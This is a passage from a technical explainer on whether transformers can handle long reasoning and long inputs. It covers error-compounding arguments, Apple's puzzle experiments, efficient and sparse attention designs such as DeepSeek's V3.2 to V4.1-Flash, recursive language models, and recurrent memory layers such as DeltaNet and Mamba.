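The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing written later can repair them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes trained models whose work is checked. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate in the example falls to 0.00001, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.7% to 95%.

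Many tokens also have little effect on whether an answer is right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the errors that make an answer wrong occur at a small number of key tokens, and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If only errors in those 9% could make the answer wrong, the chance of success at e = 0.001 would be 64%.

Even if both assumptions held, the limit on task length would rise as the error rate per step, e, fell. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to calculate that success drops to 50% at about 0.69/e steps, which is 690 steps for e = 0.001 and 6,900 for e = 0.0001. Small gains in accuracy per step can therefore make much longer tasks feasible.

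Measured accuracy doesn't fit LeCun's formula well. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, covering eight repetitive tasks such as reversing a list. They got a much better fit by assuming that small errors in attention add up along the text and produce a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where r is a noise rate. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. With a constant error rate, as in LeCun's formula, a model that was 63% accurate at length 100 would be 80% accurate at 50 and 40% at 200. On Raju and Netrapalli's account, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

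A good fit doesn't prove that attention causes the errors, and the formula failed completely on one task in its original form. But if the explanation is right, it would be one of the few pieces of evidence here against attention specifically.

Errors also make later errors more likely, at least in models without reasoning training. Sinha and colleagues showed this by inserting wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this was true of larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not lose accuracy this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a right answer instead of continuing the pattern of wrong ones. The removal of their earlier reasoning from the text may also have helped, because they worked out each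 turn afresh.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

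The researchers analysed 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move. They allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, models without reasoning matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without it.

In Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, their first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 moves. Near the point of failure they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt made no real difference. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

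*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Each move in Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens, so the answer for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 allowed. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The Apple researchers also counted River Crossing cases with six or more pairs as failures, although these have no solution if the boat holds three people. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution, several models got 15 disks right, though the number of trials was small.

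Including the impossible puzzles was a clear mistake, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them in a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. The output limit explains much less of the failure, because the answer for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model move each disk with a tool and see the result, but this did not let it handle more disks before its accuracy collapsed.

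Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could solve River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

A constant error rate can't explain the sudden failures in Tower of Hanoi. A model that solved the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time would, at the same error rate per move, solve the nine-disk puzzle 61% of the time, but R1 and Claude almost never solved it. Raju and Netrapalli found a curve that does drop this suddenly, and they offer it as an alternative to a "collapse of reasoning". Sinha and colleagues add that the models start with the right plan and follow it for many moves, so they fail in carrying it out.

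Outside help can greatly improve a model's execution of a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. Each call to a model handles a single move, and the system samples answers until one is ahead by k votes. If each answer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree, the chance of accepting a wrong move is 1/(1 + 99ᵏ). A run of a million moves would then finish without an error about a third of the time with k = 3, and about 99% of the time with k = 4.

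The Apple results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures by themselves. They are weak evidence against transformers, because a transformer with a chain of thought has more than enough theoretical power to solve Tower of Hanoi, and Shojaee and colleagues did not test whether another architecture would do better.

### The mathematical results of 2026

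On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had guided the search from a simpler setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

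In September, OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models can't reason through long problems. If each line of the Riemann proof had even a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could repair, all 17 million lines would have come out right about once in 24 million attempts. Lean makes errors repairable because it rejects a faulty step, and the author can then write another. LeCun could fairly answer that his formula doesn't describe a model with a proof checker. The Apple results can also be right, since those models had no checker and had to get every move right the first time.

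The results come from whole systems, which in Alpöge's case included a proof checker and an expert mathematician, so they don't show what a transformer can do alone. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the full architecture of its models, which could include recurrent or looped layers. The proofs therefore can't show whether attention is enough for reasoning at this level.

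## Handling long inputs while keeping attention

A chain of thought increases the memory and computation that attention needs, because each of its tokens is added to the KV cache. Developers can reduce both without giving up attention. The network can store less data for each token, store fewer entries than there are tokens, or read only some of what it stores. Software around the network can also keep most of the input out of the context window.

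### Smaller entries and sliding windows

Grouped-query attention makes several query heads share one set of keys and values. For the 60-layer model in the earlier example, this cuts the cache for a million tokens from about 2 TB to 246 GB. Each head still has its own queries, so heads in the same group can attend to different tokens, but they all compare their queries with the same keys.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, uses a learned matrix to compress each token's vector into a short latent vector c, and caches c instead of full keys and values. Each head has its own matrix U that turns c back into a key, k = Uc, and another that turns it into a value. The software doesn't have to rebuild the keys, because q·(Uc) equals (Uᵀq)·c. It multiplies the query by Uᵀ once and compares the result with every stored c. Rotating the keys to mark position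 would break this shortcut, so the model stores position in a separate small key that all heads share.

The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, gives typical sizes of 512 numbers for c and 64 for the position key. In the example, each token then takes up 576 × 60 × 2 = 69,120 bytes, and a million tokens take up 69 GB. This is 28% of the grouped cache and 3.5% of the original 2 TB. All heads share the same 512 numbers, so some detail may be lost, but every token keeps its own entry. The number of comparisons also stays the same, so each query at the millionth token is still compared with a million keys.

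A layer with a sliding window attends only to the most recent tokens, which limits both memory and comparisons. If 45 of the 60 layers in the grouped model had a window of 1,024 tokens, the cache for a million tokens would fall from 246 GB to about 62 GB, nearly all of it in the other 15 layers. Information from older tokens can still reach later ones, because each windowed layer can carry it up to 1,023 tokens further. In theory 45 layers could carry it about 46,000 tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the effective distance is much shorter.

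Models with sliding windows usually keep full attention in some layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses it in 18 of its 36 layers, according to Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining*. They note that a plain window discards every token that leaves it, and that keeping the first few tokens permanently in view recovers only part of the lost accuracy.

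### Native Sparse Attention

Sparse attention chooses tokens by relevance instead of recency. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek design that gives each query three views of the text. The first is a coarse view of the whole text. A small network compresses each block of neighbouring keys into one key, does the same for values, and the query attends to all the compressed blocks. The attention weights from this step also rank the blocks, and in the second view the query attends to the original keys and values in the highest-ranked ones. The third view is a sliding window. Learned gates between 0 and 1 weight each view's contribution to the output.

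If a text has 64,000 tokens and one compressed key for every 16 tokens, the model compares each query with 4,000 compressed keys. If it also compares the query with the tokens in 16 blocks of 64 and a window of 512, it makes about 5,500 comparisons per query instead of 64,000. The number of compressed keys still grows with the length of the text, so total computation remains quadratic, but this growing part needs a sixteenth as many comparisons as full attention.

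The design selects whole blocks because graphics processors read adjacent memory much faster than scattered entries. Yuan and colleagues also observed that neighbouring keys tend to be similarly important. Heads that share keys must choose the same blocks, because the hardware would otherwise have to load every block that any of them chose.

Many earlier methods added sparsity only after a model had been trained with full attention. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that the top 20% of tokens in such a model receive only about 70% of the attention, so cutting the rest can damage heads that retrieve distant facts. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model with sparse attention from the start, on 260 billion tokens, and compared it with a full-attention counterpart. On average, the sparse model did at least as well on general benchmarks, long inputs and written reasoning. It was also much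 faster at 64,000 tokens, in both training and generation. This is stronger evidence than most later comparisons provide, because the two models were otherwise similar.

### The indexer in V3.2

DeepSeek's V3.2 selects individual tokens with a separate component called the lightning indexer. For each earlier token s, the indexer calculates a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜⱼ · ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

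Here qₜⱼ is a small query from indexer head j, kₛ is a small key for the earlier token, and wₜⱼ is a weight calculated from the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have dot products of 4 and −3 and weights of 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2. The model then applies ordinary attention only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the 128,000th token, that is 1.6% of the text so far.

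The indexer has to score every earlier token, so its computation is still quadratic. It uses much less compute than full attention because it has few heads and works with 8-bit numbers. The theorem by Haverbeck and colleagues suggests that a complete scan is hard to avoid if the choice has to be right on every input. The cache doesn't shrink either, because a later query may select any token.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. The company first froze the rest of the network and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to reproduce the distribution of full attention, summed over all heads. It then switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

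V3.2's experimental version performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus on short and long tasks, and users in a public comparison of chatbots rated the two about equally. It scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. These results suggest that a large model can switch from full to sparse attention with little loss in performance. The gain on AA-LCR doesn't show that sparse attention is better, because the experimental version had also received more training.

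Batista and colleagues show that some models need no retraining. They took six models in which many layers already used less compute than full attention, and restricted the full-attention layers to a window of recent tokens, the first 256 tokens and a selection of 32-token pages. For each page, the software stores the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the page's keys. These values give an upper limit on how well any key in the page can match a query, so the software can rank pages without checking each key.

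A search procedure chose the window and budget for each layer. For every model, it found a setting whose average accuracy on 21 datasets stayed within half a percentage point of the original's. Generation was up to 2.2 times as fast as the original at 256,000 tokens, but slower on short texts. The accuracy tests went up to only 64,000 tokens, so they don't show whether accuracy holds at the lengths with the largest speed gains.

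### Compressed sparse attention in V4 and V4.1

V3.2 reads fewer entries but stores all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also stores fewer, by alternating two kinds of layer. A layer with compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a learned weighted average over eight neighbouring tokens, so adjacent entries overlap. An indexer scores these entries, and attention reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in the larger model, V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash. A layer with heavily compressed attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens and reads them all. Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

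For a million tokens, the indexer in a compressed sparse layer scores 250,000 entries, while a heavily compressed layer reads about 7,800. Both numbers grow with the length of the text, so total computation is still quadratic. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers with an indexer in V4-Flash and 20 with heavy compression. The heavily compressed layers therefore hold only about 3% of the long-range entries in V4-Flash's cache.

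V4 also adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, so a head's weights can add up to much less than 1. When nothing in the text matches a query, the head can output something close to zero instead of a mixture of irrelevant values.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. Its cache is about 2% of the size needed with a common form of grouped attention. On LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long texts, V3.2 scored 40.2, V4-Flash 44.7 and V4-Pro 51.5 before their final training. V3.2 already had sparse attention, and the models also differ in size and training data, so these scores don't show how V4 would have done with full attention.

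Most layers in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, don't keep a long-range cache of their own. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* divides the 40 layers into two halves. In the first half, two layers use only a sliding window, and the other 18 form three groups of six. The first layer of each group stores one entry for every two tokens and selects 512 of those entries. The other five reuse the entries and the selection. In the second half, only the first layer stores entries, one for every token. The other 19 layers reuse those entries, and four of those layers make a new selection.

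The stored entries are also small. Each has 512 numbers at 4 bits plus scaling factors, which takes 288 bytes, and its indexer key takes another 68. Three layers store half an entry per token and one stores a whole entry, so each token needs 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes. A million tokens need 0.89 GB, while the grouped model in the earlier example needs 276 times as much.

The indexing also takes less computation. The first layer of the second half scores every position, chooses 512 for itself, and builds a pool of up to 16,384 candidates from the best blocks of eight. When a later layer makes a new selection, it searches only this pool. It therefore can't select a passage that the first scan ranked too low, even if the passage has become relevant by that depth.

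Four indexers still scan the whole text, three of them at half resolution. Even so, generating a token with a million tokens of context takes only a quarter more computation than with 4,000. Reading the prompt also takes less computation, because most prompt tokens pass through only the first half of the network.

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning. Before its final training, the model performed about as well as V4-Pro, which has three times as many parameters. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better data. The company is phasing out V4-Pro in favour of V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026), so it evidently considers the compression good enough for its main product, but there is no full-attention version to compare it with.

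### Summary tokens

Kuaishou's model adds a summary token after every eight tokens of text, and it can attend only to those eight. An ordinary token attends to roughly the last thousand tokens in full, and to older text only through its summary tokens. The long-range cache is therefore an eighth of the usual size. In the hybrid version, every fourth layer keeps full attention.

The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* compares several kinds of attention under the same training. The researchers trained 1.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 400 billion tokens, and adapted an existing 4-billion-parameter model by training it on another 85 billion tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 on RULER, the synthetic test that includes retrieval, variable tracking and word counting.

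| Attention | 4B model, 16,000 tokens | 4B model, 128,000 tokens | 1.9B model, 16,000 tokens | 1.9B model, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full in every layer | 89.1 | 65.9 | 73.2 | 48.8 |
| Sliding windows, with full attention in a quarter of layers | 82.9 | 66.3 | 69.5 | 56.6 |
| Summaries in every layer | 84.8 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| Summaries, with full attention in a quarter of layers | 88.9 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 65.4 |

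The small model with summaries in every layer did worst at both lengths, so some direct access to the original text seems to matter. Mixing summaries with full attention gave the best results at 128,000 tokens, better even than full attention in every layer, possibly because softmax divides its weight among fewer entries. A larger model with more training on long texts might not show the same advantage. The training data included sequences styled like long-context benchmarks, which may have raised all the scores.

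The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a second version that also uses the summaries to find relevant passages. Most layers pool 128 summaries into one entry that covers 1,024 tokens of distant text. The remaining layers use the summaries to select blocks of the original text, then attend to those blocks in full. At 128,000 tokens, the 1.9-billion-parameter model's cache is 73.7% smaller than with full attention, and the model processes prompts 2.16 times as fast.

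The new version did worse at finding the most frequent words in a text. Selection is naturally weak at this task because every occurrence of a word counts equally and no small set of blocks contains the answer. In an earlier test on the original hybrid, the best possible choice of blocks covered about 4% of the text and kept about 82% of the attention weight. That was enough for retrieval, but a task that depends on the whole text also needs the other 18%.

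### Extending the context window

A smaller cache doesn't enable a model to use distances between tokens that were absent from its training. In the rotation scheme described earlier, pair i of a vector with d entries turns by b^(−2i/d) radians per token, where the designer chooses b. With d = 128 and b = 10,000, the slowest pair completes a turn in about 54,000 tokens, so training on 8,000 tokens covers only the first 53 degrees of that turn.

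Raising b to a million slows the rotation, so the slowest pair takes about 5 million tokens per turn. A distance of 128,000 tokens then produces an angle of 9 degrees, well within the range the model was trained on. Another method divides every position by a fixed factor, so that position 128,000 becomes position 8,000. Both methods change the angle for a given distance, and tokens a few places apart may become harder to distinguish. Some further training on longer texts is therefore usually necessary.

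Kuaishou trained its small models on 250 billion tokens in sequences of 8,000 tokens. It then raised b from 10,000 to a million and trained them on another 50 billion tokens at each of three longer sequence lengths, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000. DeepSeek lengthened V4's training sequences from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and then a million. V4.1-Flash started at 64,000 and switched to a million for the last 11 trillion of its 45 trillion tokens. Training on this scale would take far more compute with full attention, so attention that needs less compute can also improve accuracy by letting developers train models more on long sequences.

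Even with such training, a model doesn't handle all lengths equally well. The 1.9-billion-parameter model with full attention had been trained on 128,000-token inputs, but its RULER score fell from 76.1 at 4,000 tokens to 48.8 at 128,000.

### Keeping text outside the network

All the methods described so far reduce the resources needed to process each input token. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) distinguishes them from methods that reduce the number of tokens the model receives, and notes that developers can in principle combine the two.

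Retrieval is the most common way to send the model fewer tokens. Software splits the documents into passages, searches for the ones most relevant to the question, and puts only those in the prompt. Sparse attention also selects by relevance, but it selects again for every token and in several layers, using the model's intermediate results, while a simple retrieval system selects once, before the model has processed anything. If a contract's termination clause refers to a definition 200 pages earlier, a search for "termination" may miss the definition. An agent that can search again after reading the clause is more likely to find it.

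Agents that work for hours also fill their context windows with their own actions. Many systems then have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. To reduce 200,000 tokens to 2,000, the model has to predict which details will matter later. It might drop an error message that becomes important the next day, or a restriction the user mentioned once. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the chance that the detail is still there after five summaries is 59%. Keeping the full record in a file reduces this risk, but only if the model retrieves the missing details when they are needed.

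Recursive language models let the model decide how to read its input. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, stored the input as a variable in a Python session instead of in the prompt. The model writes code to print, search or split the text. It can also call a language model on any piece and save the answer in another variable, so no single call has to take in the whole input. For example, to count the complaints in 10,000 customer letters, it could write a Python loop that sends 100 letters at a time to another model and adds up the counts.

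The researchers tested GPT-5 as the main model and used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls on pieces of the input. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software repositories. BrowseComp-Plus requires the model to combine facts from several of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model must classify many short entries and count or compare the categories, while in OOLONG-Pairs it must find all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

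| Task and input length (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with repeated summaries | Python session, no calls to other models | Full recursive system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 6 to 11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.5 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the inputs didn't fit in its context window. The recursive system cost about $0.99 per question on average. The researchers estimate that reading the same documents in full would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 even with GPT-5 mini, if its window had been large enough.

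The OOLONG-Pairs inputs were only 32,000 tokens long and fitted easily in GPT-5's context window, so the window's size can't explain its failure there. A list of 1,000 entries has nearly 500,000 pairs, and a program can check them all once a model has labelled each entry. Much of the improvement on this task probably comes from using code, which would help a model with any architecture.

Calls to other models helped most where the task required judging the meaning of many entries. On the other two tasks, the Python session alone gave most of the benefit. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the system did better on CodeQA without the extra calls (66%) than with them (56%). GPT-5 alone did better than the recursive system on short inputs.

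Recursive systems can lose information too. A keyword search misses a passage that uses different words, and a model call that receives only one piece of the text can't detect a contradiction with another piece. The original text stays available, so the main model can correct such errors if it detects them.

### How much need remains for a new architecture

DeepSeek's results weaken the argument that long inputs require a fixed-size memory. A recurrent layer with 64 heads, each storing a 128 × 128 table of numbers at 2 bytes per number, would need 2.1 MB of memory, and 40 such layers would need 84 MB. V4.1-Flash's long-range cache stays smaller than that until the text reaches about 94,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the cache is about 11 times as large as the recurrent layers' memory, but still under 1 GB.

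The remaining scan will matter more as texts get longer. As a text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the scan and other work that increases with length add about a quarter to V4.1-Flash's computation per token. If this work keeps growing in proportion to length, it will equal the rest of the computation at around 4 million tokens and be 25 times as large at 100 million. Retrieval and recursive systems can already search collections of that size, though they are better suited to questions about a stored text than to a continuous stream of events.

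It is still uncertain how much accuracy the largest models lose with more efficient attention. In the studies above that trained matching models with and without full attention, the models had at most 27 billion parameters. Batista and colleagues compared identical weights in models of up to 397 billion parameters, but those models already used more efficient layers for much of their depth, and the accuracy tests stopped at 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek tested its larger models, but compared successive products that also differ in other ways. The weakness on word counts also suggests that averages over many benchmarks can hide losses on tasks that depend on the whole input.

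A fixed-size memory wouldn't necessarily do better on those tasks. Sparse attention keeps an entry for every token or small group of tokens, and selects among them after reading the question. A recurrent layer has to select what to keep as it reads, often before it reaches the question. It may do well at keeping a running count, which takes only a few numbers, but badly at recalling one clause from a long contract.

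## Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

A recurrent layer has to store everything it may need later in a fixed-size memory. Much of the research on these layers concerns how each token updates that memory. With better update rules, recurrent layers have matched attention on short texts, at least in models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They are still much worse at recalling exact details, and no update rule can fully fix this.

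### Attention without softmax

Full attention has to keep every key because softmax applies an exponential to each query–key score. The software can't do that until it has both the query and the individual key. Now suppose a layer uses the plain dot product q·k as the weight, with no exponential and no division by the total. Its output for a query q is then

(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₙ)vₙ

The query enters every term in the same way, so the layer can add up the rest in advance. It keeps a matrix W, which starts at zero, and updates it for each token:

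W ← W + vkᵀ

Here vkᵀ is the table of every entry of v multiplied by every entry of k, and the product Wq equals the sum above. In this method, called linear attention, the layer can discard each key and value after adding vkᵀ to W, and W stays the same size whether the text has ten tokens or ten million. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) derives a slightly more general version, which first transforms the queries and keys so that their dot products approximate the exponential.

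A small example shows what the layer loses. Let keys have two entries and values be single numbers, so that W is just a pair of numbers. The layer reads the key (1, 0) with the value 5, then the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 2. Addition gives

W = 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6)

Looking up the first key returns 6.2 instead of 5, and looking up the second returns 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 5.0 instead of 2. Because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6, each lookup adds 60% of the other key's value. Perpendicular keys would not interfere, but at most 128 keys with 128 entries each can be mutually perpendicular, and a long text has far more tokens.

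### Correcting and forgetting

A layer called DeltaNet reduces the interference with the delta rule. It looks up the new key before writing, and writes only the difference between the value it wants and the value it gets:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

In the example, the memory after the first pair is (5, 0). Looking up the second key returns 3, which is 1 too high. With a write strength of β = 1, the layer subtracts the second key from the memory once and gets (4.4, −0.8). The second key now returns exactly 2, and the first returns 4.4, so the error on the first pair has halved from 1.2 to 0.6. With β = 0.5, the layer would have made half the correction, and the second key would return 2.5. The layer calculates β from the current token, usually as a number between 0 and 1.

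*FG²-GDN* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same update as one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The error to reduce is ½(Wk − v)², and β is the learning rate. Some other designs train more complex memories this way.

DeltaNet can correct one association at a time, but it has no quick way to clear out old ones when a document changes subject. Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate α, a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the token. It multiplies the whole memory by α before the correction, so every stored association fades by the same factor. For example, a gate of 0.5 would turn (4.4, −0.8) into (2.2, −0.4).

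*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention for Moonshot's Kimi Linear model. This method has a separate gate for each channel, or entry of the key. Gates of 1 and 0.5 would turn (4.4, −0.8) into (4.4, −0.4). A layer could then store the names of the parties to a contract in channels that fade slowly, and the clause it is reading in channels that fade quickly.

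Researchers have since refined this control. Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate gates for erasing and writing. Sun and colleagues give β a separate value for each channel. In models with 340 million parameters, *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) found that per-channel gates also worked best for its additions to the rule.

The gains are modest. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on common-sense questions was 52.1% with Gated DeltaNet, 52.3% with Kimi Delta Attention and 53.1% with Gated DeltaNet-2. The paper's own version of Kimi Delta Attention, which uses a different formula for the gate, scored 54.1% with a similar training recipe. Implementation details seem to matter at least as much as the choice between these rules.

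### Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM

Mamba's designers arrived at a similar update from control theory. State-space models start from an equation for a system that changes continuously, such as a circuit or a spring:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

The state is h, the input is x, and h′ is the state's rate of change. The output is C·h. Text arrives in steps, so the layer advances the system by a time step Δ for each token:

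h ← e^(ΔA) h + ΔB x

In S4, an earlier state-space model, A, B, C and Δ are the same for every token, so the layer updates its state the same way for an important word as for a filler word. Mamba calculates B, C and Δ from the current token. Δ controls both how much of its state the layer keeps and how much of the new input it adds. If A = −1, a layer with Δ = 0.01 keeps 99% of its state and adds 1% of the new input, while one with Δ = 2 keeps 14% and adds twice the new input.

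Mamba-2 uses a single scalar A for each head, which makes the layer faster to train. If B is the key, x the value and C the query, its update is linear attention with a forget gate. It has no delta rule, so it adds each new value without subtracting what the memory already returns for that key.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes three changes. First, each update writes part of the previous token as well as the current one, which follows the continuous equation more closely and makes a separate short-range filter unnecessary. Second, the memory rotates by an angle that depends on the token, which matters for state tracking. The third change, which is optional, is to write and read several vectors per head at each step instead of one. This takes up to four times as much arithmetic but little extra time, because generating a token with Mamba takes only about 2.5 arithmetic operations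 for each byte the chip moves, while an H100 can do about 295 in the time it takes to move a byte.

Lahoti and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained identically on 100 billion tokens. Average accuracy on short-text benchmarks was 55.4% for a transformer, 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet, 56.4% for the basic Mamba-3 and 57.6% for the Mamba-3 version with several vectors. The training texts were only 2,000 tokens long, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models handle long inputs.

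| Layer | Memory after each token |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | W + vkᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | αW + Δvkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ, where D holds one gate per channel |
| Mamba-3 | αWR plus a mix of the current and previous tokens' vkᵀ, where R is a rotation |

Like Kimi Delta Attention, RWKV-7 has a gate for each channel and a correction similar to the delta rule's, but it can erase with different strength in different channels. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM networks of the 1990s, combines two kinds of layer. The first has a matrix memory with a single forget gate per head, much like Mamba-2. The second applies a nonlinear function to its state at every step, as older recurrent networks do, so it can't train in parallel the way the first kind can.

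### Training by chunks

All the updates in the table are linear in W, so software can merge steps without first computing W. For example, W ← 0.9W + 3 followed by W ← 0.5W + 1 is equivalent to the single step W ← 0.45W + 2.5. A nonlinear function between the two steps would prevent this.

The software might split a text of 8,192 tokens into 64 chunks of 128. It first calculates the combined effect of each chunk's tokens on the memory, working on all chunks at once. It then updates the memory one chunk at a time, in order. Each token's output combines what its query retrieves from the memory at the start of the chunk with what it gets from direct comparisons with earlier tokens in the same chunk, as in attention. Only 64 steps have to run in sequence, instead of 8,192, and no token needs more than 128 comparisons.

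The delta rule makes merging harder because it multiplies the memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and this mixes the channels. Sun and colleagues explain that a compact formula for products of such matrices keeps the computation manageable. The formula requires the update to erase and write with the same key, so RWKV-7, which can use different keys, needs a more general method.

A fixed-size memory helps most when the output is long. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues with sequences of 16,384 tokens, Mamba-3 took about a seventh as long as a billion-parameter transformer to read a prompt and generate text, although it read the prompt about a third more slowly.

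### The recall limit

A memory of b bits can be in 2ᵇ different states. A text of L tokens from a vocabulary of V can be any of Vᴸ texts. If two texts leave the memory in the same state, the model will give the same answer for both, so it can reproduce at most 2ᵇ texts correctly. To reproduce them all, it needs 2ᵇ ≥ Vᴸ, or

L ≤ b / log₂V

One 128 × 128 matrix at 16 bits per number holds 262,144 bits. With V = 100,000, log₂V is about 16.6, so the limit is about 15,800 tokens. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this limit for any model with a fixed-size memory. If random texts are one token longer than the limit, a model can reproduce at most one in 100,000 of them.

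By this count, the recurrent layers in the earlier example, with 40 layers of 64 such matrices, could hold about 40 million tokens, but real models fail much sooner. One reason is that a lookup is a multiplication by the matrix, so a 128 × 128 matrix can return at most 128 arbitrary values exactly, however many bits it has. Another is that the layer has to use the same memory for everything else it does.

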